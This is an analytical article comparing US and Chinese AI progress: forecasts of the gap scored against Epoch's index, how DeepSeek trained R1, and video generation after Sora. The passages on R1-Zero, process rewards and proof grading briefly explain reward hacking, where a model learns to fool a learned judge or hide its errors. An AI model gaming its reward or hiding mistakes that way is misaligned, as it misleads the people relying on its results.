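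Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said on a podcast that China was "probably two years behind" the top models (Digital Commerce 360, 2024). Norges Bank Investment Management's *Alibaba co-founder and Chair* (2024) dates the podcast to 3 April 2024. The best Chinese model in Epoch's table was then Yi-34B, which was level with the 16-month-old GPT-3.5 but behind GPT-4, which was almost 13 months old. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 five weeks after the podcast, and Qwen2.5-72B passed Claude 3 Opus, the leading US model when Tsai spoke, five and a half months after it. Tsai's estimate was longer than any of these gaps, so he overstated how far behind China was.

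### The claims of two or three years

Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote in June 2023 that China trailed in language models by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them that the gap was at least two or three years. Eleven months later, a Chinese model matched GPT-4, which had been the leading model in June 2023.

Their claim is more defensible as a description of where Chinese models stood at the time. Jeffrey Ding, one of the three authors, had studied how long Chinese labs took to match GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, he put that lag at one and a half to two years, and added that Ernie Bot fell short of ChatGPT on many language tests. In June 2023, the best Chinese models had probably passed GPT-3, which was three years old, but not GPT-3.5, which had been available in ChatGPT for six months. A gap of two years is therefore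 possible, if measured from when US models had reached the same level. But the surge in Chinese models came within a year, so the three were wrong to conclude that Americans need not worry about an imminent one.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a similar estimate in May 2024. He put the American lead at "two or three years probably", which he called an eternity in his field, according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*. Analytics India Magazine reports that he was speaking at the AI Expo for National Competitiveness, a Washington conference. DeepSeek-V2 was released the same week.

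People continued to claim that China trailed by years after Chinese labs had matched GPT-4. In July 2024, a writer for Fortune (2024) who had attended an AI conference in Shanghai agreed with Tsai, but changed his "probably two years" to "at least two years". Part of the evidence was an image generator from Moore Threads, a Chinese chip company, that had drawn a baby with bright fuchsia skin. One weak product is little evidence of how good a country's best models are. The article also argued that Chinese models were stuck because they could only learn from data inside China's internet firewall. Whatever effect the firewall had, Chinese labs matched that month's leading US model in five or six months.

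### Shorter estimates

By autumn 2024, some estimates of China's lag had fallen. Roey Tzezana, an expert quoted in South China Morning Post's *China is a year behind US in AI models*, said in September that China was six months to a year behind in text generation. The article warned that OpenAI's new o1 model might widen the gap.

Towards the end of the year, Schmidt told Bloomberg that he had believed China was two to two and a half years behind and was "now wrong", according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. He had changed his mind because of new Chinese models, including Qwen and another that was apparently Tencent's Hunyuan. He thought China had caught up or was very close behind.

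Schmidt went further at Harvard in November 2024, speaking of the US falling behind and pointing to China's electricity supply, subsidies and success in assembling enough chips (Mao and Patel 2024, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*). On the same stage in October 2023, he had said that the US was leading. At the time of the 2024 talk, the best Chinese model on Epoch's scale was about six months behind the US frontier.

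DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, persuaded many other people that the gap was small. In March, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that it was unrealistic to expect a US lead of "more than a year or two", according to *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S.* (Lim, 2025). This was correct, but it only set an upper limit, which would have held even if the gap had been three times as long. In May, *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security intelligence company Recorded Future, gave a more precise estimate of three to six months, which overlaps with the five to eight months in Epoch's scores.

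### Claims that the US lead was gone

In November 2017, Schmidt forecast that the US would stay ahead for five more years and that China would then catch up "extremely quickly", according to the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017). The US was still ahead five years later, in the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Schmidt gave no figure for how quickly China would catch up, but Chinese labs have since come within months of the frontier. He also expected China to overtake the US before long, which it has not done on Epoch's index.

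In spring 2026, Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap at two to three months, down from 12–14 months. The best Chinese model was more than five months behind at the time, according to Epoch's scores.

Axios ran the boldest headline, *China just erased America's AI lead*, in July, after the release of Kimi K3. The article opened by saying that America's "commanding lead" was gone. It relied on user votes on Arena, where Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website that people see) and ranked above Opus 4.8 for general text. The headline was wrong by the rule, because Kimi K3 was four to five months behind on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index supports the article's narrower claim that Kimi K3 had caught up with models that defined the frontier "just weeks ago".

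Axios also reports that American AI leaders and officials had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month gap, and suggests that Kimi K3 had made these obsolete. The estimates were accurate until the day before K3's release, when the best Chinese model was seven to eight months behind. K3 shortened the gap by about three months.

A week later, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) correctly put China "just a few months" behind. It also quoted Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, who warned that high test scores might not reflect real learning, as when schools teach pupils to pass exams. If she is right, every gap in the table below is too short, including those that seem to contradict the older claims.

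Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* claims that the overall lead has changed hands more than once since early 2025. That is true of some leaderboards but not of the ECI.

The table gives both gaps in months. In some rows, the time to match is a range because Epoch gives one score to two versions of DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024 and March 2025. If the score applies only to the later version, R1 was the first to match. Recorded Future's row has a range because Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) comes within a point of o3, the leading US model in May 2025, only in Epoch's newer scores. Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) scored higher than o3. "Very close" counts as up to three months.

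| Who and when | Claim | Subject | Backward-looking gap | Time to match | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023 | "at least two or three years" | Language models | 6–36 | 11 | Too long |
| Tsai, April 2024 | "probably two years" | Top language models | 13–16 | 6 | Too long |
| Schmidt, May 2024 | "two or three years probably" | AI in general | 2–14 | 4 | Too long |
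| Fortune, July 2024 | "at least two years" | Generative AI | 4–16 | 5–6 | Too long |
| Tzezana, September 2024 | "half a year to a year" | Text generation | 4–5 | 3–4 | Right, narrowly |
| Schmidt to Bloomberg, late 2024 | Caught up or "very close behind" | Language models | 6 | 1–2 | Right |
| Schmidt at Harvard, November 2024 | US behind China | AI development | 6 | 1–2 | Too short |
| CSIS, March 2025 | No more than "a year or two" | AI and chips | 3–6 | 3 | Right, but loose |
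| Recorded Future, May 2025 | "three to six months" | AI models | 5–8 | 6–9 | Right |
| Asia Society, spring 2026 | "two to three months" | Frontier models | 5–7 | No match by mid-August | Too short |
| US officials and AI leaders, before Kimi K3 | Six to 12 months | Frontier models | 7–8 | No match by mid-August | Right |
| Axios, July 2026 | US lead "gone" | Advanced AI | 4–5 | No match by mid-August | Too short |
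| DW, July 2026 | "just a few months" | Top-tier AI | 5–6 | No match by mid-August | Right |

The "years" claims were further off than the later ones. Tsai's estimate was at least eight months too long, and the Axios headline's was four or five months too short. The verdicts on the four "years" claims stay the same if China matched GPT-4 in September 2024 instead of May.

### Whether "behind" meant something else

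One defence of the claims that China trailed by years is that they were about chips, depth of research or the use of AI across the economy. If so, a Chinese model that matches GPT-4 doesn't refute them.

The wording mostly rules this out. Toner, Xiao and Ding explicitly applied "years, not months" to language models. Tsai was also talking about the top language models, and cited chips as a cause of the delay. He said that US export restrictions had "definitely affected" Chinese companies and predicted that China would eventually make advanced chips itself, according to Le in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’*. Schmidt's "in the case of AI" is vaguer and might have covered chips as well. But he withdrew his estimate because of new language models, so he evidently thought that models could prove it wrong.

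The claims about chips proved more accurate. Toner, Xiao and Ding found that 17 of the Chinese models they studied used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese-made ones, and they described China's chip industry as several generations behind. Years later, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, called computing power the most significant Chinese disadvantage, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. The forecasters wrongly assumed that a country years behind in chips must be years behind in models. Chinese labs could still buy or rent American chips, and matching a known result may take less computing power than finding it first.

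Toner, Xiao and Ding also thought that Chinese labs depended too heavily on foreign research to take the lead. They compared China to a slower cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, who would lose speed if the leaders did. A quick match to GPT-4 doesn't refute this, because labs that rely on others' research can stay close behind without being able to take the lead. A better test would be a long period in which American labs stopped producing new research for Chinese labs to follow, and that hasn't happened.

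Ding (2023), testifying to the US Senate's intelligence committee, distinguished a country's ability to innovate from its ability to spread a technology widely. For example, a military can be the first to field an advanced system but slow to adopt it throughout its forces. An article in China Leadership Monitor applies this distinction to *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, a report by Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, and argues that assessments centred on innovation exaggerate China's challenge to the US. This is a reasonable objection to judging national power by model releases, but it doesn't support a claim that Chinese models were two years behind.

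### Claims that cannot be scored

Some well-known statements about AI competition between the US and China contain no estimate of the gap. Schmidt, who led a commission on AI and national security for the US Congress, told the Hoover Institution that the commission's main conclusion was that America was not yet ready to win the coming AI competition. That judgement about preparation could be true whether the US was ahead or behind. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a forum post that collects failed predictions, quotes the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy as seeing "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. Events have made this look complacent, but it doesn't include a gap in months that could be checked.

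Other claims depend on a condition that has not been met. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that the US would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2026, a contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' discussion of DeepSeek V4 wrote that the US could gain a lead of years by closing the loopholes in its controls on chips, models and chipmaking tools. That claim is compatible with a gap of a few months today, because the loopholes remain open.

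Other estimates are hard to check because it is unclear what period they refer to. Eric Schmidt's website repeats his estimate of two to three years in an undated answer about his first trip to China in three years. DW's article says China was once "up to five years" behind, but not when or according to whom. No gap in Epoch's data since 2023 comes close to five years, but DW may have meant an earlier period.

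The remaining forecasts aren't due yet. Recorded Future expects that China will not take a lasting lead over the US by 2030. Chinese AI leaders at a summit at Tsinghua University put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking companies like OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20%. One of them thought even that might be optimistic. A single outcome will be weak evidence of whether 20% was a good estimate. Elon Musk's forecast that China will match the mid-2026 frontier by early 2027 will be easier to judge, if people agree on the test.

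## Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. DeepSeek released a similar model within ten weeks. Four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek published a model that matched o1's mathematics scores, along with most of the method used to train it. On Epoch's broader index, though, no Chinese model matched o1 until May 2025.

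### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score to 83%, and ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

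Two charts in the same post were probably more useful to rivals than any single score. They showed o1's AIME accuracy rising with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the computing power o1 spent on each problem. Both charts had logarithmic axes, so steady gains in accuracy required multiplying the computing power. OpenAI also published o1-preview's chains of thought for several hard problems. A competent lab could learn that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked and that more of it worked better, and could see what a successful chain looked like.

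OpenAI did not describe the learning algorithm, the training problems or how it scored the model's attempts. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users and gave them a summary written by the model. Its stated reasons included user experience, the wish to monitor unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation, and "competitive advantage". Hiding the text also kept rivals from training on it.

In September the public could use o1-preview, which scored 45%, but not the model that scored 74%. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December, and Epoch AI dates the version it tested to 17 December.

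### The Chinese replies

DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat site on 20 November 2024 and let users read the whole chain of thought. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight model, on 28 November. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek's R1 both came out on 20 January 2025. The table shows the scores that developers reported for their own models, in per cent, with one attempt per problem. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

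| Model | Date | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1, September version | Shown 12 September 2024 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 52.5 | 91.6 | 58.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 50.0 | 90.6 | 65.2 |
| o1, December version | 17 December 2024 | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 |
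| Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 77.5 | 96.2 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The November models beat o1-preview in mathematics but were well behind it on GPQA's science questions. DeepSeek later tested QwQ-32B-Preview and measured 54.5% on GPQA, almost 11 points below the score Alibaba had reported. By the end of November, Chinese labs had arguably matched o1-preview in mathematics, but not overall.

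R1 came much closer to the full o1. It led by 0.6 points on the AIME, which is less than a fifth of one problem, since the two 2024 exams had 30 problems in total. It trailed by about four points on GPQA, and on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, it scored 30% while o1 scored over 40%. *DeepSeek-R1* by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) takes its scores for the December o1 from OpenAI's reports, because DeepSeek had trouble getting access to the model from China. Such second-hand comparisons need care. For the September o1, the paper lists a rating of 1,843 on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, while OpenAI's launch post gives 1,673.

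Kimi k1.5 is less famous than R1, partly because Moonshot didn't release the weights. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot used reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, without searching through alternative solutions or scoring individual steps, but it put more emphasis on letting the chain of thought grow very long. The two Chinese labs had arrived at such similar methods by the same day, which suggests that the missing details were not very hard to work out once OpenAI had shown that the general approach worked.

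The speed of DeepSeek's first response to o1 also suggests that the company had done some of the work before September 2024. Its learning algorithm dates from February 2024, seven months before o1-preview.

### R1-Zero and rewards that a program can check

Before building R1, DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero to find out whether reasoning could develop without worked examples after pretraining. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, and used a fixed template to instruct it to write out its reasoning and then its answer.

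A program scored each attempt for accuracy and format. To check accuracy, it compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran the model's code against test cases. To check format, it confirmed that the reasoning was between the right markers. Guo and colleagues chose not to use another neural network as the judge because a model in training can learn to fool such a judge without producing better answers, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

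During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%, above the 83.3% that the September version of o1 reached with the same method. R1-Zero's chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens (word fragments) to thousands. The model also began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, although training rewarded only correct answers and the right format.

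Although the reinforcement learning used no worked examples, DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI models, which the team says it did not add on purpose. The base model could therefore already produce plenty of reasoning for reinforcement learning to select from.

Nature published a revised version of the paper in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Nature Asia gives R1-Zero's AIME score in that version as 77.9%, up from 71.0%, which puts it slightly ahead of the September 2024 o1 instead of slightly behind. R1-Zero's GPQA score also rose, from 73.3% to 75.8%, while R1's scores on both tests stayed the same.

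### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

The algorithm's full name is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers and the program gives each one a reward. GRPO then calculates an advantage for every answer, which is how much better or worse it did than its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the rewards in the group. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* gives the reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which is a simple example that leaves out the format reward.

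Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Other results give other advantages:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
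|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | |

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A rare success or a rare failure has a large effect. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, none is more accurate than the others, so the model learns nothing about accuracy from that question. The training problems therefore have to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, but not so hard that it always does.

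The full objective also limits how far the model can move in one update. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Each answer then contributes

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*) − β*D*

and training adjusts the parameters to make the average contribution as large as possible. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, the correct answer in the first row could add at most 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08 before the penalty, so there would be nothing to gain from making it more than 20% likelier in one go. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

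An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. Using this network takes a lot of computing power, and the prediction is difficult when the only reward comes at the end of a chain of thought that may change direction several times. GRPO instead compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need the second network.

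### The supervised stages

R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek built R1 in four steps to fix this.

1. The team fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand long worked solutions. Some were R1-Zero's own, which human annotators had tidied up.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, much as it had for R1-Zero.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions and kept the good ones. It added examples of writing and factual question-answering, then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base again on the combined set of about 800,000 examples.
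4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests. Where a program couldn't check the answer, a neural network gave the reward, but only for some hundreds of training steps, to limit reward hacking.

The Nature version includes scores for the model after each step. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | Codeforces rating | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
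|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1,444 | 46.6 |
| After step 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1,534 | 71.7 |
| After step 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1,687 | 72.0 |
| After step 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1,746 | 78.1 |
| After step 4 (R1) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2,029 | 83.3 |

The first step made the model much better at following instructions but worse at mathematics, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. R1-Zero was already nearly as good at mathematics as R1, which scored less than two points higher on the AIME. On GPQA, R1 scored more than four points lower than R1-Zero. The extra steps mainly made the model better at programming and easier to use.

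### What DeepSeek tried without success

OpenAI had not explained how o1 worked, so outsiders had several plausible guesses. One was that it used process rewards, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Another was that it used tree search, which explores many possible continuations and extends the most promising, as strong chess and Go programs do.

The DeepSeek team tried both process rewards and tree search, and abandoned them. With process rewards, the team found it hard to define a step and harder to check whether an intermediate step was right. Human labelling was too slow, and using a neural network to judge the steps encouraged reward hacking. Tree search was difficult because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess position. When the team capped the number of continuations, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed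 a network to rate unfinished solutions by how promising they were, and the team couldn't train a good enough one.

The techniques might still work despite these failures, and the team didn't claim otherwise. But another lab with limited computing power would have had good reason to try the simple method first. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who called R1 "quite influential" in later work on reinforcement learning.

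A lab copying the method also needed a strong base model. When DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model much smaller than R1, it scored only 47% on the AIME, compared with 72.6% when it was trained on R1's written solutions instead. DeepSeek had finished its own base model less than a month before releasing R1.

### How far behind o1 was R1?

Chinese labs may have taken one month or seven to match o1, depending on the measure. DeepSeek released R1 34 days after the December version of o1, and the two were level in DeepSeek's own tests. Epoch AI's index placed R1 about halfway between o1-preview and o1. All scores below come from the edition of the index with data up to December 2025.

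| Model | Version released | ECI | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.3 | 130.1–138.5 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 | 140.0–143.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 | 136.9–141.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 141.8 | 139.0–143.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.3 | 141.9–148.4 |

On these scores, R1 passed o1-preview after 4.3 months. The original DeepSeek-V3, released a few weeks before R1, scores below o1-preview in Epoch's later edition, which lists that version separately. This edition gives DeepSeek-V3 a score of 136.5, above o1-preview's.

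The updated R1 scored within a point of o1 in May 2025, a lag of 5.3 months. Epoch counts this as a tie. The first Chinese model clearly above o1 was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking in July, a lag of 7.2 months. Epoch's later edition changes the scores slightly but gives the same dates for both.

Even the July result is uncertain, because the intervals for Qwen3 and o1 overlap, as do those for o1 and the original R1. If R1's true score was near the top of its range and o1's was near the bottom, the two could have been equal in January, and the lag would have been only a month. The data better support a longer lag, because R1's central score is three points below o1's.

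R1's weaknesses make the longer lag plausible. It could not use tools such as a search engine or calculator, did worse when prompts included examples, and was little better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering. Guo and colleagues explain that software tests ran too slowly for large-scale reinforcement learning. R1 had caught up on tasks where a program could check the answer quickly, and most people looked at tests of those tasks. In January 2025, someone who wanted help with mathematics problems could reasonably have said that China was a month behind, but five to seven months is the better estimate for general capability.

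### The longer wait for o3

OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, a month before R1 came out, and said it solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that can take professional mathematicians hours or days. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. FrontierMath's makers measured only about 10% for the version of o3 released in April 2025.

On the ECI, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking tied with o3 6.7 months after o3's release, and Kimi K2.5 passed it after 9.4 months (see the table of US record-holders). Counted from o3's December demonstration, the lags are 10.5 and 13.2 months. The date when Moonshot caught up is somewhat uncertain because Epoch AI's intervals for the three scores overlap. In the September 2026 edition, they are 145.3–148.5 for o3, 143.6–147.5 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 146.7–149.4 for Kimi K2.5.

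Chinese labs took somewhat longer to match o3 than o1, even though DeepSeek had published a working method for training reasoning models in the meantime. One possible explanation is that the main obstacle was now computing power rather than knowledge of the basic method. OpenAI's charts had shown accuracy rising with computing power, so a lab with less of it would fall behind as American labs scaled up. Another is that o3 was an unusually large advance, almost four and a half points above o1 on the ECI. A single case isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

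### Olympiad proofs and research problems

Checking a final number does not work for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs. A proof can reach the right conclusion by a faulty argument. DeepSeek had named tasks like this, where no program can reliably assign the reward, as a limit of the method it used to train R1.

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that month's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same result two days later, with marks from the olympiad's official graders. DeepSeek reported five out of six for DeepSeekMath-V2 on 27 November, 4.3 months after OpenAI's announcement, and published the model's weights.

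DeepSeek dealt with the checking problem by training one model to grade proofs and using its grades to reward another model that wrote the proofs. To make the grader harder to fool, it added a check on whether the faults the grader found were real. The proof-writing model also had to assess its own work, and received a higher reward for admitting an error than for hiding it.

The comparison slightly favors DeepSeek. The American models attempted the problems within days of the contest, while DeepSeek tested its model four months later, when solutions were widely available online, and arranged its own marking. DeepSeekMath-V2 may not have seen the solutions, but its result is weaker evidence than an official mark on fresh problems.

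Public access is even harder to compare. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers on 1 August 2025, but this was a faster version that Google rated at bronze level on the same olympiad. The gold-level version went to a small group of mathematicians. Anyone with enough hardware could run DeepSeek's model from November. The access lag was 3.9 months, counted from Deep Think's release to subscribers. If only gold-level systems count, the lag was shorter, and DeepSeek may have been the first to offer public access.

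By 2026, older competition problems no longer distinguished the leading models, as CAISI's mathematics results showed, but FrontierMath still did. Kimi K3's early FrontierMath results were below GPT-5.2 Pro's, so the lag behind that model was longer in research-level mathematics than the 7.1 months on the ECI.

A program can check FrontierMath's answers, so proof-grading can't explain the gap. However, its problems are unpublished and much harder than AIME problems. Chinese labs may do better on familiar kinds of competition problems because more training material exists for those problems, or they may lack the computing power for the longest chains of thought. The early Kimi K3 results can't show which explanation matters more.

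### The three lags

R1-Lite-Preview was the first Chinese system comparable to o1-preview to be shown and opened to the public, and R1 was the first comparable to the full o1. The full o1 is treated as demonstrated in September, when OpenAI published its scores, and as publicly available from 5 December. A Chinese system counts as comparable to o3 only if it tied with o3 on the ECI, which gives the shorter figure, or beat it, which gives the longer one, so the access and score lags are the same. All figures are in months.

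| US system | Demonstration lag | Access lag | Score lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Full o1 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 5.3–7.2 |
| o3 | 10.5–13.2 | 6.7–9.4 | 6.7–9.4 |
| Olympiad gold | 4.3 | At most 3.9 | No independent comparison |

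## Video and image generation after Sora

OpenAI showed Sora, a text-to-video model, on 15 February 2024 but didn't open it to the public for another ten months. By then, people could use Kling, a comparable model from Kuaishou. Chinese companies matched later US advances in video within about four months, and their models led Artificial Analysis's text-to-video ranking for much of 2026. In image generation, American models were still ahead in early 2026.

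### How Sora-type systems work

Five seconds of video at 1280 × 720 pixels and 24 frames per second contain about 330 million colour values, too many for a model to process one by one. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes how Sora avoids doing so.

1. One network compresses the video in space and time into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent representation. A matching decoder can turn the grid back into pixels.
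2. The system cuts the grid into spacetime patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short time. The patches play the role that tokens play in a chatbot.
3. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, learns to recover clean patches from noisy ones.

OpenAI did not publish Sora's compression ratio. If a compressor shrinks the height and width by a factor of 8 and the number of frames by 4, and each patch covers 2 × 2 cells of the resulting grid, a five-second clip becomes 108,000 patches. A 16-second clip has 3.2 times as many. In a standard transformer, every patch exchanges information with every other patch, so the longer clip needs about ten times as much computation for this step.

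The third step is called diffusion. During training, the system mixes random noise into the patches. *TIDE* (2025), a paper on diffusion transformers for images, gives the usual formula, in which *x*₀ is a clean value, ε is the noise and *a* sets how much of the clean signal survives:

*x* = √*a* · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*) · ε

The transformer receives only the noisy value *x* and estimates the noise, ε. Training adjusts its parameters to minimize the average squared error, (ε − estimate)².

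For example, if *a* is 0.64, the clean value is 0.5 and the noise is 1, then the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the transformer estimates the noise as 0.9, the squared error is 0.01, and solving the formula for the clean value gives (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.575, close to the true 0.5. OpenAI describes Sora as predicting the clean patches rather than the noise, but either one can be calculated from the other.

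To make a video, the system starts with a grid of noise. Guided by the text prompt, the transformer removes the noise a little at a time until a clean grid is left for the decoder. The starting grid can be any size, so one model can produce clips of different lengths and shapes.

### What was public before Sora, and what OpenAI added

Sora's central design was 14 months old when OpenAI showed the model. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the U-Net, the network that most diffusion models then used, with a transformer that worked on patches of compressed image data. They found that the more computation the transformer used per image, the closer its images came statistically to real ones. Their largest model beat all earlier diffusion models on a standard image test. William Peebles later co-wrote OpenAI's report on Sora. According to *Generated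 Video Gets Real(er)*, a newsletter article about Sora's announcement, other researchers had already used transformers and diffusion separately for video.

OpenAI's main contribution was evidence that the combination worked for video on a large scale. Its report compared samples from the same prompts at different stages of training, and the quality improved markedly with more computing power. Rivals could see from this where to spend their money, as they later could from the charts OpenAI published for o1. OpenAI also reported that training on videos in their original shape gave better framing than cropping them to squares, and that training on detailed captions written by another model made Sora follow prompts more closely.

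OpenAI explicitly left model and implementation details out of its report on Sora, including how many parameters the model had, what videos it was trained on and how much computing power the training took. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) lists Sora at about 30 billion parameters, but this can't be checked against OpenAI's report.

### The Chinese replies

The open-source project Open-Sora published its first version in March 2024, within six weeks of OpenAI's report. By June it could generate clips of up to 16 seconds at up to 720p, and its developers said they had reproduced nearly all the techniques in the report (*Open-Sora* (2024)). The project shows that OpenAI's published outline was enough to build a working system, though not necessarily one that matched Sora's quality.

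Shengshu, a Beijing start-up, and Tsinghua University announced Vidu in late April. *Vidu* (2024), the paper that followed in May, describes the model as "on par with Sora", though it reports clips of up to 16 seconds at 1080p and Sora's could last a minute. The evidence for parity was thin because the team had no access to Sora. It ran some of OpenAI's published prompts through Vidu and compared the results with OpenAI's own clips. The paper also reports that Vidu made occasional errors of detail and sometimes broke the laws of physics. Vidu's transformer, U-ViT, came from research published before Sora, so the team did not have to start from OpenAI's report.

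Kuaishou released the first version of Kling in June 2024, according to vc.ru's *FT*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times report. OpenAI opened Sora to the public about six months later, in December, according to *Sora*, an unsigned reference page. Kling began with a waiting list, though, and opened to people worldwide only in late July, which shortens its lead over Sora to about four and a half months. Luma, a Californian start-up, also opened its Dream Machine video generator in June, so Kling was not ahead of every American product.

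MiniMax's Hailuo followed later in 2024. OpenAI has never published Sora's weights, but Tencent published HunyuanVideo's in December, the month of Sora's public release, and Alibaba published Wan's early in 2025.

Products often fell short of their demonstrations. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* lists video lengths of 5–20 seconds for Sora, which was demonstrated at a minute, and 4–8 seconds for Vidu, which was demonstrated at 16 seconds. The 2026 figures below come mostly from *Best Video Generation AI Models in 2026* (2026), a blog post by the software company Pinggy. The figures for Kling 4.0 come from etnet's *快手可靈新一代視頻生成模型Kling 4.0上線，單次可生成最長30秒視頻*.

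| System | Date | Longest clip in one pass | Highest resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, as shown | February 2024 | 60 seconds | 1080p |
| Vidu, as shown | April 2024 | 16 seconds | 1080p |
| Sora, as a product | December 2024 | 20 seconds | 1080p |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | October 2025 | 8 seconds | 4K |
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | February 2026 | 15 seconds | 4K |
| Gemini Omni Flash (Google) | May 2026 | 10 seconds | 4K |
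| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | July 2026 | 30 seconds | 1080p |
| Wan 3.0 (Alibaba) | August 2026 | 30 seconds | 1080p |
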